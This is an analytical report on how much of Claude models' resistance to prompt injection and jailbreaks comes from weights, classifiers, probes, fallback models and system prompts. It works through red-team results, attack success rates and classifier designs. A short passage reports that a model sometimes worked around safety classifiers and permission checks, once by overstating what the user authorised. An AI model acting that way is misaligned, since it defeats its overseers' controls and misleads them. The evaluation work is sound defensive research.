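The last column, the protected rate divided by the unprotected one, varies far too much for a single ratio to describe the safeguards. They cut the rate by a factor of about 60 for Opus 4.8 but only 2.5 for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview was much harder to attack than Opus 4.8 without safeguards but slightly easier with them, although the second difference is only three scenarios (eight broken for Mythos Preview and five for Opus 4.8).

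The safeguards may have worked less well around some models than others. The few attacks that beat Mythos Preview may have been unusually well disguised, which would explain why the safeguards missed many of them too. But disguise can't explain the result for Sonnet 4.6. Half of all attacks worked on it, so they can't all have been well disguised, and the safeguards still let nearly half of them through.

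Mythos 5 is the clearest case of a newer model doing worse. Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April 2026 and Mythos 5 in June. Without safeguards, the attack success rate in the browser rose from 5.9% for Mythos Preview to 29.7% for Mythos 5, and the number of broken scenarios rose from 18 to 71. With safeguards, the success rate fell from 2.4% in May to zero in July. The model had become about five times easier to attack, but better safeguards more than made up for it, so someone who compared only the protected results would wrongly conclude that the model itself had become safer.

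Other tests had given little sign of this. In June, Anthropic described Mythos 5 as broadly comparable to Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview under attack, and said it had the best result so far on Gray Swan's benchmark of prompt injections. The July version of that benchmark had 1,130 fixed attacks in 28 scenarios, covering coding, other tools and computer use. Anthropic reported that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed 2.6% of the time against an unprotected Mythos 5 and 5.9% against Sonnet 5. In the browser test, however, Sonnet 5 did better than Mythos 5 by a factor of about 30. A model can evidently be robust in one setting and weak in another, so an average over settings would be a poor guide to how it performs in either.

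The largest improvement from a new model was in the Sonnet line. Without safeguards, the success rate of browser attacks fell from 50.7% for Sonnet 4.6 to 0.93% for Sonnet 5, and the number of broken scenarios fell from 98 to 9. Sonnet 5 without safeguards was also much harder to attack than Sonnet 4.6 with safeguards.

The results for Opus 4.8 help isolate the effect of changing the safeguards. Its unprotected rates are the same in the May and July cards, but its protected rate fell from 0.5% with May's safeguards to 0.08% with auto mode. The weights had not changed, so a new model can't explain the fall. Chance might explain it, since the number of broken scenarios only fell from five to one. With thinking off, the number rose from none to one.

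### Computer use

In the computer-use test, the agent operates ordinary programs through their windows and buttons. The attacker is Shade, as in the coding test, with 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios, 2,800 in total. The protected versions have injection probes but no classifier on actions, so they have less protection than the browser agents in auto mode. With thinking on, Anthropic's cards for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 give these results:

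| Model | Without probes | With probes |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% (6 of 14 scenarios) | 6.21% (9 of 14) |
| Sonnet 5 | 2.25% (4 of 14) | 1.46% (4 of 14) |
| Mythos Preview | 0.43% (3 of 14) | 0.32% (3 of 14) |
| Mythos 5 | 0.82% (4 of 14) | 0.46% (3 of 14) |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.46% (1 of 14) | 0.61% (2 of 14) |
| Opus 4.8 | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 5.11% (8 of 14) |
| Opus 5 | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 0.25% (1 of 14) |

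No rate here is zero, so we can divide the improvement from Opus 4.8 without probes to Opus 5 with probes between the new model and the probes. The new model's Shapley share is about 83% in percentage points and 84% in logarithms. Its share is even larger when measured by the number of broken scenarios, because the probes didn't prevent any scenario from being broken on either model.

The size of the improvement depends on the starting point, though. VentureBeat reported a rate of 17.8% for Opus 4.6, the Opus model of February 2026. The rate fell to 0.46% with Opus 4.7, rose to 7.14% with Opus 4.8, and fell to 0.54% with Opus 5. Anthropic correctly called the last step a large improvement over Opus 4.8, but a company that moved directly from Opus 4.7 to Opus 5 would have seen no improvement.

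The probes made less difference against a persistent attacker than against single attempts. They roughly halved Shade's success rate per attempt against Sonnet 4.6, yet Shade broke more scenarios with them on. Across the seven models in the table, Shade broke 26 scenarios without probes and 30 with them. The probes are unlikely to have caused the increase. Anthropic traced the increase for Opus 4.8 to one scenario in which none of the 200 attempts worked without probes and one worked with them. But the results suggest that an attacker with 200 attempts can usually find one that the probes miss. VentureBeat reports a somewhat better result for Opus 4.6, where safeguards reduced the number of broken scenarios from 11 to 8.

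All of these figures are rough because they come from only 14 scenarios. The 0.54% for Opus 5 amounts to about 15 successful attempts, all in the same scenario. The probes reduced that to about seven, also in that scenario, so their apparent benefit on Opus 5 provides almost no evidence about their effect on other tasks.

### The effect of thinking

Thinking is a third component, alongside the weights and the safeguards. For Opus 4.8 without safeguards, its effect was in opposite directions in different tests:

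| Test | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 17.44% (38 of 40 scenarios) | 7.03% (23 of 40) |
| Browser use | 17.8% (60 of 129) | 31.5% (81 of 129) |
| Computer use | 6.21% (9 of 14) | 7.14% (7 of 14) |

The differences in coding and in the browser are unlikely to be due to chance, even allowing for clustering within scenarios. The difference in computer use could easily be noise, since the rate per attempt rose while the number of broken scenarios fell.

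It isn't clear why thinking helped in one setting and hurt in another. Thinking could help a model notice that an instruction came from a file and not from the user, but it could also let the model reason its way into following the instruction. The attacks also differed, since Shade generated the coding attacks, while people wrote the browser attacks and refined them on Opus 4.7. If they had found attacks that exploit thinking, Opus 4.7 should have done worse with thinking on, but its browser rates were almost the same with thinking (40.0%) and without it (41.1%). Thinking raised the rates for Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview by only two or three points, so the large effect seems specific to Opus 4.8.

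The measured improvement from a new model also depends on the thinking setting. In the browser without safeguards, replacing Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8 lowered the success rate by 8.5 points with thinking on and by 23.3 points with it off. A company that turned thinking on when it changed the model would see the rate fall from 41.1% to 31.5%, and could not tell from those two numbers that the new model did much better with thinking off.

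The July results can't reliably extend this comparison to newer models because, according to Anthropic, Gray Swan's mistake with the thinking setting affected Claude 5 models in general. Sonnet 5's July computer-use rates were reported as 2.25% with thinking and 6.04% without, but both probably come from runs with thinking. If so, two runs of much the same system differed by a factor of 2.7, so a difference of that size in a test with 14 scenarios may not reflect a real difference between systems. The mistake also hid a real effect, since attacks succeeded about twenty times as often with thinking off in the corrected computer-use test of Opus 5. Opus 4.8 is not a Claude 5 model, so the mistake doesn't affect its results.

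### Other companies and later models

Other companies' results allow less of this comparison. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a score of 0.963 for resisting known attacks through connectors, which link a model to outside services, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4 with thinking. If the score is the share of attacks resisted, the failure rate rose from 0.2% to 3.7%, but one score per system is not enough to tell whether the weights or something around them caused the rise. Meta's figures isolate the effect of safeguards. On AgentDojo, a public test with 97 tasks, a classifier and a second program that audits the agent's behaviour together cut attack success from 17.6% to 1.75% without a new model.

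In September 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) described the model as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. The system card reports similar or better results on every prompt injection test, but also a greater tendency than in previous models to follow some malicious instructions. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that this weakness concerns text that users paste themselves, such as an email or a document they haven't read closely. The following month, Pogorelec's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reported that the small Haiku 5.5 had also improved.

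The weakness in Opus 5.5 may matter more than its size suggests, because Anthropic's injection probes inspect the results of tool calls, while pasted text reaches the model in the user's own message. Unless Anthropic has extended the probes to user messages, they would miss these attacks, and users would depend on the model alone or on a classifier that checks its actions afterwards. The browser and computer-use tests would not reveal the problem, since their hidden instructions are in the web pages and programs that the agent looks at.

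## What happens when a safeguard hands the request to another model?

Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifier, meant to stop people using the model for hacking, passes the requests it flags to the older Claude Opus 4.8. When this fallback is on in Anthropic's prompt injection tests, the table lists a score averaged over both models under Fable 5.1 alone. Some of the attacks counted against Fable 5.1 actually succeeded against Opus 4.8.

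Anthropic first included fallbacks in its prompt injection tests in September 2026. It had decided that outside testers such as Gray Swan must keep the blocking classifiers on as its models became more capable. It also included fallbacks in its own browser test.

### Two models behind one score

The clearest case is the original coding test, where Gray Swan's Shade attacker succeeded in 9.26% of its attempts against Fable 5.1 without injection probes. But Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that got a valid response, and attacks succeeded on 9.77% of those. Fable 5.1 answered the other 369 itself, and no attacks succeeded on them.

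The published score combines these figures as follows:

system rate = q × f + (1 − q) × d

Here q is the share of requests that fall back, f is the attack success rate on the requests that the fallback model answers, and d is the rate on those that the main model answers directly. For Fable 5.1 this gives 0.95 × 9.77% + 0.05 × 0% = 9.28%, which matches the published 9.26% apart from rounding. The formula holds however the models behave, as long as all the figures come from the same set of requests, so readers can use it to check published figures against each other or work out a missing one.

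Because q is so close to 1, the score depends almost entirely on Opus 4.8. If a tenth of the attacks that reached Fable 5.1 had succeeded, the system would have scored 9.78% instead of 9.28%, a difference too small to detect with 40 scenarios.

The test can't rank Fable 5.1 against Fable 5 either. Opus 4.8 answered 99% of Fable 5's requests, four percentage points more than it answered for Fable 5.1, so the test mostly compared Opus 4.8 with itself. Fable 5 scored 9.70%, 0.44 points higher than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic describes the two as comparable. Even this small gap probably has little to do with the new weights, because four percentage points fewer fallbacks, at a success rate of 9.77%, would lower the score by 0.39 points.

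Fallbacks are much rarer in ordinary use. Anthropic's June launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, puts them at under 5% of sessions, and *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 fell back on roughly 8% of Artificial Analysis's general tasks. But a prompt injection score depends on how often requests containing an attack fall back, which may be much more often if the injected text itself sets off the classifier. When Gray Swan ran its stronger attacker on the same 40 scenarios, about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests fell back, compared with 95% for the original attacker. The share therefore seems to depend on the attacks as well as the tasks.

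### What the direct answers can show

The absence of successes in 369 requests is weak evidence that the weights of Fable 5.1 improved on the previous ones, because the sample is small. If the requests were independent, a true success rate of up to about 0.8% would be consistent with this result at 95% confidence, and clustering within scenarios would raise that limit. In July, 0.45% of Shade's attempts against Mythos 5 succeeded on this test. At that rate, 369 independent requests would produce no successes about one time in five.

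The direct rate can also be biased because the classifier determined which requests reached Fable 5.1, and a larger sample would not fix this. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 attacks are blatant and would succeed 2% of the time against Fable 5.1, while the other 50 never succeed. If the classifier catches all the blatant ones, the direct rate is zero, although the model's rate on the full 1,000 would be 1.9%. A classifier that mostly caught clumsy attacks would instead leave Fable 5.1 with an unusually high share of well-disguised ones, which would make the model look worse than it is.

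The September test alone barely narrows down how often attacks would have succeeded if Fable 5.1 had handled every request. The rate could be zero if the model would have resisted every flagged attack, or about 95% if it would have followed them all. The results for Mythos 5 make the upper end very implausible, but that model has different weights. To measure the rate, testers would have to either run Fable 5.1 with the classifiers off, as Gray Swan did with Mythos 5 and Opus 5 in July, or record which requests the classifiers flag while still letting Fable 5.1 answer them.

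The stronger attacker provides better evidence. It succeeded in 56.87% of attempts against Fable 5.1, but every success came from an answer by the fallback model, Opus 4.8. The formula implies that about 89% of the attacks on Opus 4.8 worked. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests directly and none succeeded, which puts the upper limit on the success rate for those requests at about 0.1% if they were independent. The unflagged attacks were probably not all weak, because the same attacker broke Opus 5 and Fable 5 directly, although each model answered a different selection of requests. Fable 5.1's weights are probably more robust than Fable 5's against this attacker, but it is still unclear by how much.

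### The same weights with and without fallback

Gray Swan ran the original coding test on two sets of weights both without fallback, in July, and with it, in September. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share the same weights, so the July score for Mythos 5 and the September score for Fable 5 form one of the pairs. With thinking on, the shares of attempts that succeeded were:

| Weights | July, no fallback | July, no fallback, with probes | September, fallback | September, fallback and probes |
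|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.18% | 2.68% | 0.39% |
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | 0.45% | 0.41% | 9.70% | 2.42% |

In September, 57% of requests to Opus 5 and 99% of requests to Fable 5 fell back to another model. Without probes, the success rate was almost 5 times as high as in July for Opus 5, and more than 20 times as high for Fable 5's weights.

Both products already had fallbacks in July, but the July test left them out, so these increases don't mean that customers became less safe over the summer. The July scores measure the weights, while the September scores measure something closer to the product. In July, the programmer Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's Boris Cherny calling Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet", and the evidence for that claim came from tests of the weights. In June, Anthropic had likewise described how well Mythos 5 "(and by extension Fable 5)"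 resisted attacks on agents. Extending the result to Fable 5 is reasonable for the weights, but on this coding test it is badly wrong for the product.

The two tests may have differed in more than fallback. Anthropic may have adjusted the classifiers or other settings between them. Gray Swan also corrected its mistake with the thinking setting, but that mistake affected only the runs labelled "without thinking". Results vary from run to run as well. On the computer-use test, the rate for Opus 5 fell from 0.54% in July to 0.18% in September, with one broken scenario each time. But on the coding test, the number of broken scenarios for Opus 5 rose from 13 to 27 out of 40, which is hard to explain by chance.

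None of Sonnet 5's requests fell back to another model, so it would be a good control if Anthropic retested it in September. Its rate with thinking was 0.3% in both July and September, with 7 broken scenarios each time, and its computer-use results with thinking also match closely. Anthropic may therefore have reprinted the July figures, in which case they can't show whether anything else about the test changed.

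The Opus 5 result also shows how much it matters which requests are passed on. If every September success against Opus 5 came through the fallback, attacks succeeded on about 4.7% of the requests that Opus 4.8 answered (2.68% divided by 0.57). If some came from direct answers, the rate was lower. On the requests passed on from Fable 5.1, it was 9.77%. Attacks on Opus 4.8 therefore succeeded about twice as often when it stood in for Fable 5.1, with the same attacker and the same 40 scenarios. The likely reason is that the two products sent it different requests, since Anthropic notes that Fable 5.1's safeguards trigger more readily than those of Opus 5. Putting the 9.77% and Opus 5's direct rate from July into the formula would have predicted a score of 5.8% for Opus 5, more than double the measured 2.68%.

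### When one safeguard weakens another

In these tests, a safeguard against hacking made prompt injection easier, because it handed requests to a model that resists injections less well than the original. The probes offset much of this increase. With both safeguards, the rate of successful injections was slightly lower than with neither for Opus 5 (0.39% against 0.56%), but more than five times as high for the weights of Fable 5 (2.42% against 0.45%).

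The fallback also changes how useful the probes appear. In September, the probes cut successful attacks on Fable 5 by a factor of 4. In July, on the same weights without fallback, the reduction was only a factor of 1.1, which could be chance. Most of the attacks that the probes stopped in September probably worked only because Opus 4.8 was answering. Someone who measured the probes only on Fable 5 would credit them with a large benefit, when much of that benefit came from compensating for a weakness that another safeguard had introduced. Anthropic says it is working to improve how its classifiers interact.

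Safeguards can also affect what the main model does. While monitoring its own staff's use of Fable 5.1, Anthropic found that the model in rare cases worked around the safety classifiers to finish a task, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Together with similar behaviour, such as working around broken permission checks, these cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored responses.

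### Who answered in the other September tests

Fallback had a large effect in some of the September tests and almost none in others. The table gives the results for Fable 5.1 without injection probes. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the shares and counts Anthropic published.

| Test | Share that fell back | Attack success after fallback | Attack success when Fable 5.1 answered |
|---|---|---|---|
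| Coding, original attacker | 95% | 9.77% | 0 of 369 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | about 64% | about 89% | 0 of 2,826 |
| Browser use | about 16% | about 12% | about 0.9% |
| Computer use | 10% | about 0.4% (1 success) | about 0.04% (1 success) |
| Gray Swan's fixed attacks | 23% | 0.06% (1 of 1,653) | 0.07% (4 of 5,471) |

The browser test of Fable 5.1 involved three models, because it falls back to Opus 5 for biology as well as to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 took over in 11% of the 1,100 attempts. About 17% of those attempts succeeded, making up 20 of the 29 successful attacks. Opus 5 took over in 5% of attempts, and one succeeded. The other 8 successes were against Fable 5.1 itself. Fable 5.1's overall attack success rate of 2.64% was slightly worse than Opus 5's 2.09%, but the difference may come entirely from fallbacks, which the Opus 5 figure also includes. In the auto mode test of four models,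 only one attack succeeded, against Fable 5 after it had fallen back to Opus 4.8. Anthropic checked all the successful browser attacks by hand and judged the scenarios to be low severity.

On Gray Swan's set of 1,804 fixed attacks, success rates were almost the same whether Opus 4.8 or Fable 5.1 answered. Anthropic concludes that fallbacks do not reduce robustness on this benchmark. That may be true of the overall score, but the figures don't show that Opus 4.8 resists these attacks as well as Fable 5.1 does, because the two models answered different kinds of request. About half of the coding attempts fell back to Opus 4.8, compared with under 10% of those involving computer use or other tools. Coding was also one of the easier areas to defend. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 0.3% of the time in coding and 4.1% in computer use. Opus 4.8 therefore faced mostly coding attacks, while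 Fable 5.1 faced most of the computer-use attacks, so equal overall rates could hide a difference between the models. A fair comparison would use coding attacks alone and need more successes, since one success in 1,653 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.3%.

On the same benchmark, 60% of attempts against Fable 5 fell back to another model. Attempts succeeded 1.13% of the time after fallback and 1.43% of the time when Fable 5 answered directly. By the mixture formula, the overall rate must lie between those two figures, but Anthropic reports a score of 0.6% for an attacker with one attempt. The headline score must weight attempts differently from the breakdown, perhaps by averaging over scenarios, so readers can't use the breakdown to split the headline score into fallback and direct answers.

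Fallback may complicate the results for Opus 5.5 as well. Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt injection test, but it had also given Opus 5.5's cybersecurity safeguards a temporarily wider safety margin. A wider margin may send more requests to a fallback model, so the interpretation of the comparison depends on the share of each model's requests that fell back.

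### Is it safer to fall back to a weaker model?

Fallback also affects how well a system behaves when nobody is trying to inject instructions. In its behavioural audit, Anthropic has one AI model put another through many simulated conversations and tasks, then scores the behaviour on a range of measures. In July it ran about 1,000 of these investigations on Opus 5 with the production classifiers on. The full system did slightly worse than Opus 5 alone on several measures, including willingness to help with forbidden cyberattacks, though it still did better than earlier models on that one. Anthropic explains that Opus 5 is similar to or better aligned than Opus 4.8 on almost every measure it tests, so a fallback hands the request to a somewhat less aligned model.

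Anthropic found the same pattern for Fable 5.1 in September, when the fallback models answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused. That comparison is harder to interpret because the setups differed in two ways. Fable 5.1 had all the classifiers and could hand requests to a fallback model, while Mythos 5.1 had no cybersecurity classifiers and its remaining classifiers could only block requests.

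Anthropic nevertheless believes that Opus 5 with fallback is safer than Opus 5 alone, because Opus 4.8 is less capable and can help an attacker less. It argues that scores this low mostly measure whether a model is willing to help, not how much harm the help could do. The expected harm depends on both. If the fallback model helps twice as often, the system is safer only if each instance of help does less than half as much damage. Anthropic's other tests partly support this argument, since they found Opus 5 better at cybersecurity tasks than Opus 4.8, and Mythos 5 better still. But the audit does not measure damage, so the claim that the system is safer depends on a judgement about how to combine separate measurements of willingness and capability.

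The argument is much weaker for prompt injection. An agent needs little skill to forward someone's private messages, and Opus 4.8 can do that about as well as Fable 5.1. The harm depends mainly on what the agent can access, which a fallback usually leaves unchanged. A less capable fallback model is therefore worse for this kind of attack if it follows injected instructions more often.

A company could avoid the problem by blocking flagged requests, which makes f zero in the formula. On the original coding test, Fable 5.1 would have had no successful attacks, but it would have left about 95% of the requests unanswered. Outside testers faced the same trade-off when they measured Fable 5's abilities. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, which tests models on economically useful tasks, published one set of scores that included the answers from Opus 4.8 and another that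 counted every refusal as a failure. Artificial Analysis published only blended scores.

Another option is to choose a fallback model that resists injections better. Sonnet 5 let through 0.3% of Shade's attempts on the original coding test. If it had done equally well on the requests that Fable 5.1 handed over, the system would have let through about 0.95 × 0.3%, or 0.29%, of attempts. That is roughly a thirtieth of the published figure, with no change to Fable 5.1's weights. Anthropic would first have to check that Sonnet 5 gives hackers no more help than Opus 4.8 does.

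## How much of the resistance to harmful requests comes from classifiers and system prompts?

When the user is the attacker, the defences are the model's own training to refuse, the system prompt and the classifiers. Classifiers provide most of the resistance to jailbreaks in the few subjects they cover, such as chemical weapons and hacking. When harmful requests don't include a jailbreak, recent Claude models avoid giving harmful help about 95% of the time or more without any system prompt, and the claude.ai system prompt prevents most of the remaining failures. System prompts and classifiers both lead to more refusals of harmless requests, and classifiers also use computing power and somewhat reduce performance on ordinary work.

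### The first classifier study

In early 2025, Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic measured jailbreaks against one model with and without a pair of classifiers, one on the user's input and the other on the model's output (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). A helpful-only model wrote harmful and harmless examples based on a "constitution", a written list of rules about which content to allow and which to block. The team trained the classifiers on these examples, along with paraphrases, translations and known kinds of jailbreak. After every token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, so it can stop an answer partway through.

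The team then tried jailbreaks about chemical weapons that it had kept out of training. The model alone refused 14% of them, and the model with classifiers stopped over 95%. The model's own refusals can account for at most 14 of the 95 points, so the classifiers' share is at least 85%, whichever is counted first. The test favours classifiers, though, because people design jailbreaks to get past a model's refusals. The model alone would probably have stopped a much larger share of plain harmful requests.

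The added safeguards raised refusals in ordinary use of Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points, or about 3,800 more per million requests, and increased computing costs by 23.7%.

The study's other main result is about an earlier prototype, which 405 invited participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours attacking for rewards of up to $15,000. None of them got answers to all ten forbidden questions in even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. One person seemed to have managed it, but the team traced that success to a fault in how it had deployed the system. The prototype refused substantially more requests than the later version, which raised refusals by 0.38 points. Because the team tested the later version with automated attacks, the study doesn't show that this version would withstand thousands of hours of human attacks.

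A successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), describes a design that is much more practical to run. One classifier judges each answer together with the conversation that led to it, because some answers look harmless in isolation. To save computing, a lightweight first check passes only suspicious exchanges to a second classifier that uses more compute. Anthropic later used this arrangement for Fable 5.1's hacking safeguards. Suppose the first check adds 1% to the compute used, the second classifier would add 24% if it ran on everything, and the first check flags 5% of traffic. The average added compute is then 1% + 5% × 24%, or 2.2%. The drawback is that attacks the first check misses never reach the second classifier.

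*Constitutional Classifiers++* suggests that future work could feed the classifier's signals into the way the model chooses its words, or train the model so that its answers are harder to disguise. Either change might improve safety, but it would make it harder to tell how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from the classifier.

### Fable 5's return

Fable 5's relaunch in July 2026 is a rare case of a company changing a safeguard around a model it had already released. A jailbreak found by researchers at Amazon led the US government to impose export controls on 12 June, three days after the model's launch. Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

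Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a newly trained classifier as the fix and mentions no change to the model. It doesn't say that the weights stayed the same, but they almost certainly did, since Anthropic kept the model's name and brought the model back in under three weeks. The improvement therefore came from the classifier.

The size of the improvement is harder to determine. The new classifier's 99% figure applies to only one technique, and Anthropic gave no comparable figure for the old classifier. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic found could identify the same software vulnerabilities as Fable 5 had. A user might therefore get much the same information from Opus 4.8, unless that model's own safeguards prevent it. Government testers examined both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong",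 so their assessment doesn't help distinguish the two.

Anthropic defended the original system by arguing that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work. It had deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin, and it said the jailbreaks reported so far had mostly unlocked only requests within that margin. This argument is reasonable, but it makes jailbreak counts harder to interpret. A wider margin blocks more harmless requests, which leads to more "successful jailbreaks" that do no harm. Two systems with the same number of known jailbreaks can therefore differ a great deal in how dangerous those jailbreaks are.

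Anthropic admitted that the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Before that change, in June, Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* had already judged the filters almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model, and gave the question "What is protein?" as an example. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that false alarms are hard to avoid in biology because researching a treatment can require scientists to produce the dangerous compounds that cause the disease.

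Anthropic says Fable 5.1's hacking safeguards cause fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but more than Opus 5's. Against the adaptive attacker with 400 calls, Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5. Together, these results would mean that the classifiers improved, if the change of model did not affect robustness. Anthropic ran the attack test only with the safeguards on, so it can't rule out an effect from the new model.

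### Why did safeguards work better on Opus 4.8 than on Opus 4.7?

In May 2026, Anthropic tested Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks in which a model tries to reproduce known vulnerabilities in open-source software. The figures are the shares of tasks each model completed on its first try:

| Model | Safeguards off | Safeguards on | Share of success that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
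| Opus 4.7 | 73.1% | 7.1% | 9.7% |
| Opus 4.8 | 78.8% | 1.0% | 1.3% |

The tasks are undisguised requests, so the results show how much of this work the safeguards recognise. They are not attack success rates, and they give little evidence of how well the safeguards would resist a jailbreak.

Without safeguards, Opus 4.8 is slightly more useful to hackers than the older model, scoring 5.7 points higher (left-hand column). With safeguards, it scores 6.1 points lower. Weaker hacking skills can't explain that drop, so the safeguards must have worked better around Opus 4.8, either because Anthropic had improved them or because something about the model makes its hacking easier to detect.

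The card gives some support to the first explanation. It lists "improved real-time cyber safeguards" among the protections for Opus 4.8, but doesn't specify whether the test of Opus 4.7 used the same version. If both tests used the same version, the difference comes from how the safeguards interact with each model.

These safeguards are based on probes, which depend on the main model's weights, so each model needs its own. Using "the same safeguard" on both models can therefore only mean that Anthropic trained both probes on the same data in the same way. Anthropic could find out how much of the difference came from better training data or methods by training a probe for Opus 4.7 with the newest data and methods and running the test again.

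The effect of the safeguards also varied between tests. In OSS-Fuzz, a harder test, models look for unknown vulnerabilities and try to exploit them. Opus 4.8 reached a middling level of severity in 18.1% of cases without safeguards and 4.9% with them, so the safeguards cut its success rate by about 73%, compared with 99% on CyberGym. On the Firefox exploit test, Opus 4.8 produced full exploits in 8.8% of trials without safeguards, and Opus 4.7 did so in 1.2%. With safeguards on, neither model scored any points.

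The Firefox test also gives an idea of how much the classifiers matter for the most capable models. Mythos 5.1 scored 98% without safeguards. Fable 5.1 has the same weights, but Anthropic says it performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks, which would put its score at 8.8% or lower.

The models' own refusals changed much less. In a test with 61 malicious requests to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, each repeated ten times and with no additional safeguards, Mythos 5 refused 90.7% and Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3%. Opus 5 refused 83.6%, but it also helped with legitimate security work most often (99.7%, compared with 98.4% for Mythos 5.1). Mythos 5.1 therefore failed to refuse about one in ten malicious requests even without a jailbreak, and blocking those requests depends on the classifiers.

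### Ten minutes and seven hours

Another way to measure resistance is to record how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on most harmful requests in a subject. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. For biological misuse, the first took an expert 10 minutes, using a publicly known jailbreak. The second took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak.

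The institute credits a combination of changes at several companies: training models to refuse more reliably, adding real-time monitoring such as Anthropic's classifiers, and finding and fixing jailbreaks faster. The first changes the weights, the second changes the scaffolding, and the third can change either. The institute doesn't name the two systems or report a test of either one with its monitoring off, so readers can't tell how much of the 40-fold increase came from the weights and how much from the scaffolding. The two systems may also have come from different companies. Each figure describes a single attack, and an expert who happened to try the right idea early could have finished much sooner.

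The institute's comparisons within one system are more informative. It found that experts took much longer to find a jailbreak for biological misuse than for other kinds of misuse of the same model. The model's overall quality can't explain the difference, because the weights are the same. Classifiers could explain it, because companies often build them for one subject. But companies may also train a model to be more careful about biology than about other subjects, and the experts' times would look the same either way.

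Open-weight models, which anyone can download, took far less time to jailbreak than the well-defended closed ones. This gap is consistent with external safeguards providing much of the protection, but it doesn't separate their effect from that of trained refusals either. A person running an open-weight model can switch off the external safeguards and can also easily remove the trained refusals.

The institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, while participants in the 2025 classifier study found none in thousands of hours. These results may not conflict, because the participants attacked a prototype that refused unusually many requests, and they had to get detailed answers to all ten questions. More recently, Anthropic reported that Trajectory Labs, a testing company, spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1's hacking safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak or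 getting a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. This doesn't mean that Fable 5.1 is ten times as hard to break as the institute's second system, because the subjects, testers and definitions of success all differed. To measure how much expert time a classifier adds, equally skilled people would have to attack the same model with and without it.

### The bare API and claude.ai

Anthropic runs most of its misuse tests on the bare API and claude.ai, with production classifiers off. The table gives failure rates on single requests. Anthropic reported the first four rows in September and the last three in May. It updated the tests after the May report, so the two groups are not directly comparable.

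| Model | Harmful responses, API | Harmful responses, claude.ai | Over-refusals, API | Over-refusals, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Opus 4.8 | 2.02% | 0.83% | 0.36% | 0.49% |
| Opus 4.7 | 2.57% | 2.22% | 0.31% | 0.34% |
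| Sonnet 4.6 | 1.82% | 1.32% | 0.40% | 0.91% |

Every model gave harmful responses less often on claude.ai than on the API, by a factor ranging from 1.2 for Opus 4.7 to 11 for Fable 5.1. This changed the ranking of the four models in the September card. Fable 5.1 was the worst on the API but practically tied for the best on claude.ai, where Opus 5 came last.

The reduction was mostly larger for the newer models. The instructions may have improved, since Anthropic revises the prompt for new releases, or newer models may follow the same instructions more faithfully. Running one fixed prompt on every model would help separate these explanations.

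Disordered eating is a clear example of the system prompt offsetting a regression in the model. Without a system prompt, the rate of harmful responses on this subject rose from 2.12% for Fable 5 to 4.31% for Fable 5.1. On claude.ai, which uses one, the rates were 0.36% and 0.57%, a difference within the margins of error. Anthropic had added nothing about eating disorders to the prompt for this release, so the existing instructions were enough to make up for the weaker model. Neither model refused any of the harmless requests on the subject, with or without the prompt.

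A system prompt can also hide an improvement in the model. Anthropic measures political even-handedness by asking for help with opposing sides of the same issue and comparing the answers. Without a system prompt, the score rose from 94.9% for Mythos 5 to 98.3% for Mythos 5.1. The claude.ai system prompt tells the model to treat different views evenly. With that prompt, Fable 5.1 scored about the same as other recent models, so people who use only claude.ai would not have noticed the change in the weights.

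The prompt's effect can be much larger in long conversations, where a simulated user gradually steers the model towards harm. These are the shares of conversations in which the model behaved appropriately throughout, first on the API and then on claude.ai:

| Model | Suicide and self-harm | Child safety | Elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 60% → 94% | 84% → 100% | 90% → 88% |
| Opus 5 | 69% → 90% | 86% → 99% | 91% → 91% |
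| Sonnet 5 | 63% → 90% | 88% → 96% | 91% → 87% |
| Fable 5 | 58% → 100% | 88% → 98% | 88% → 93% |
| Opus 4.8 | 58% → 78% | 91% → 95% | not reported |
| Opus 4.7 | 44% → 72% | 83% → 97% | not reported |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 70% → 82% | 95% → 84% | not reported |

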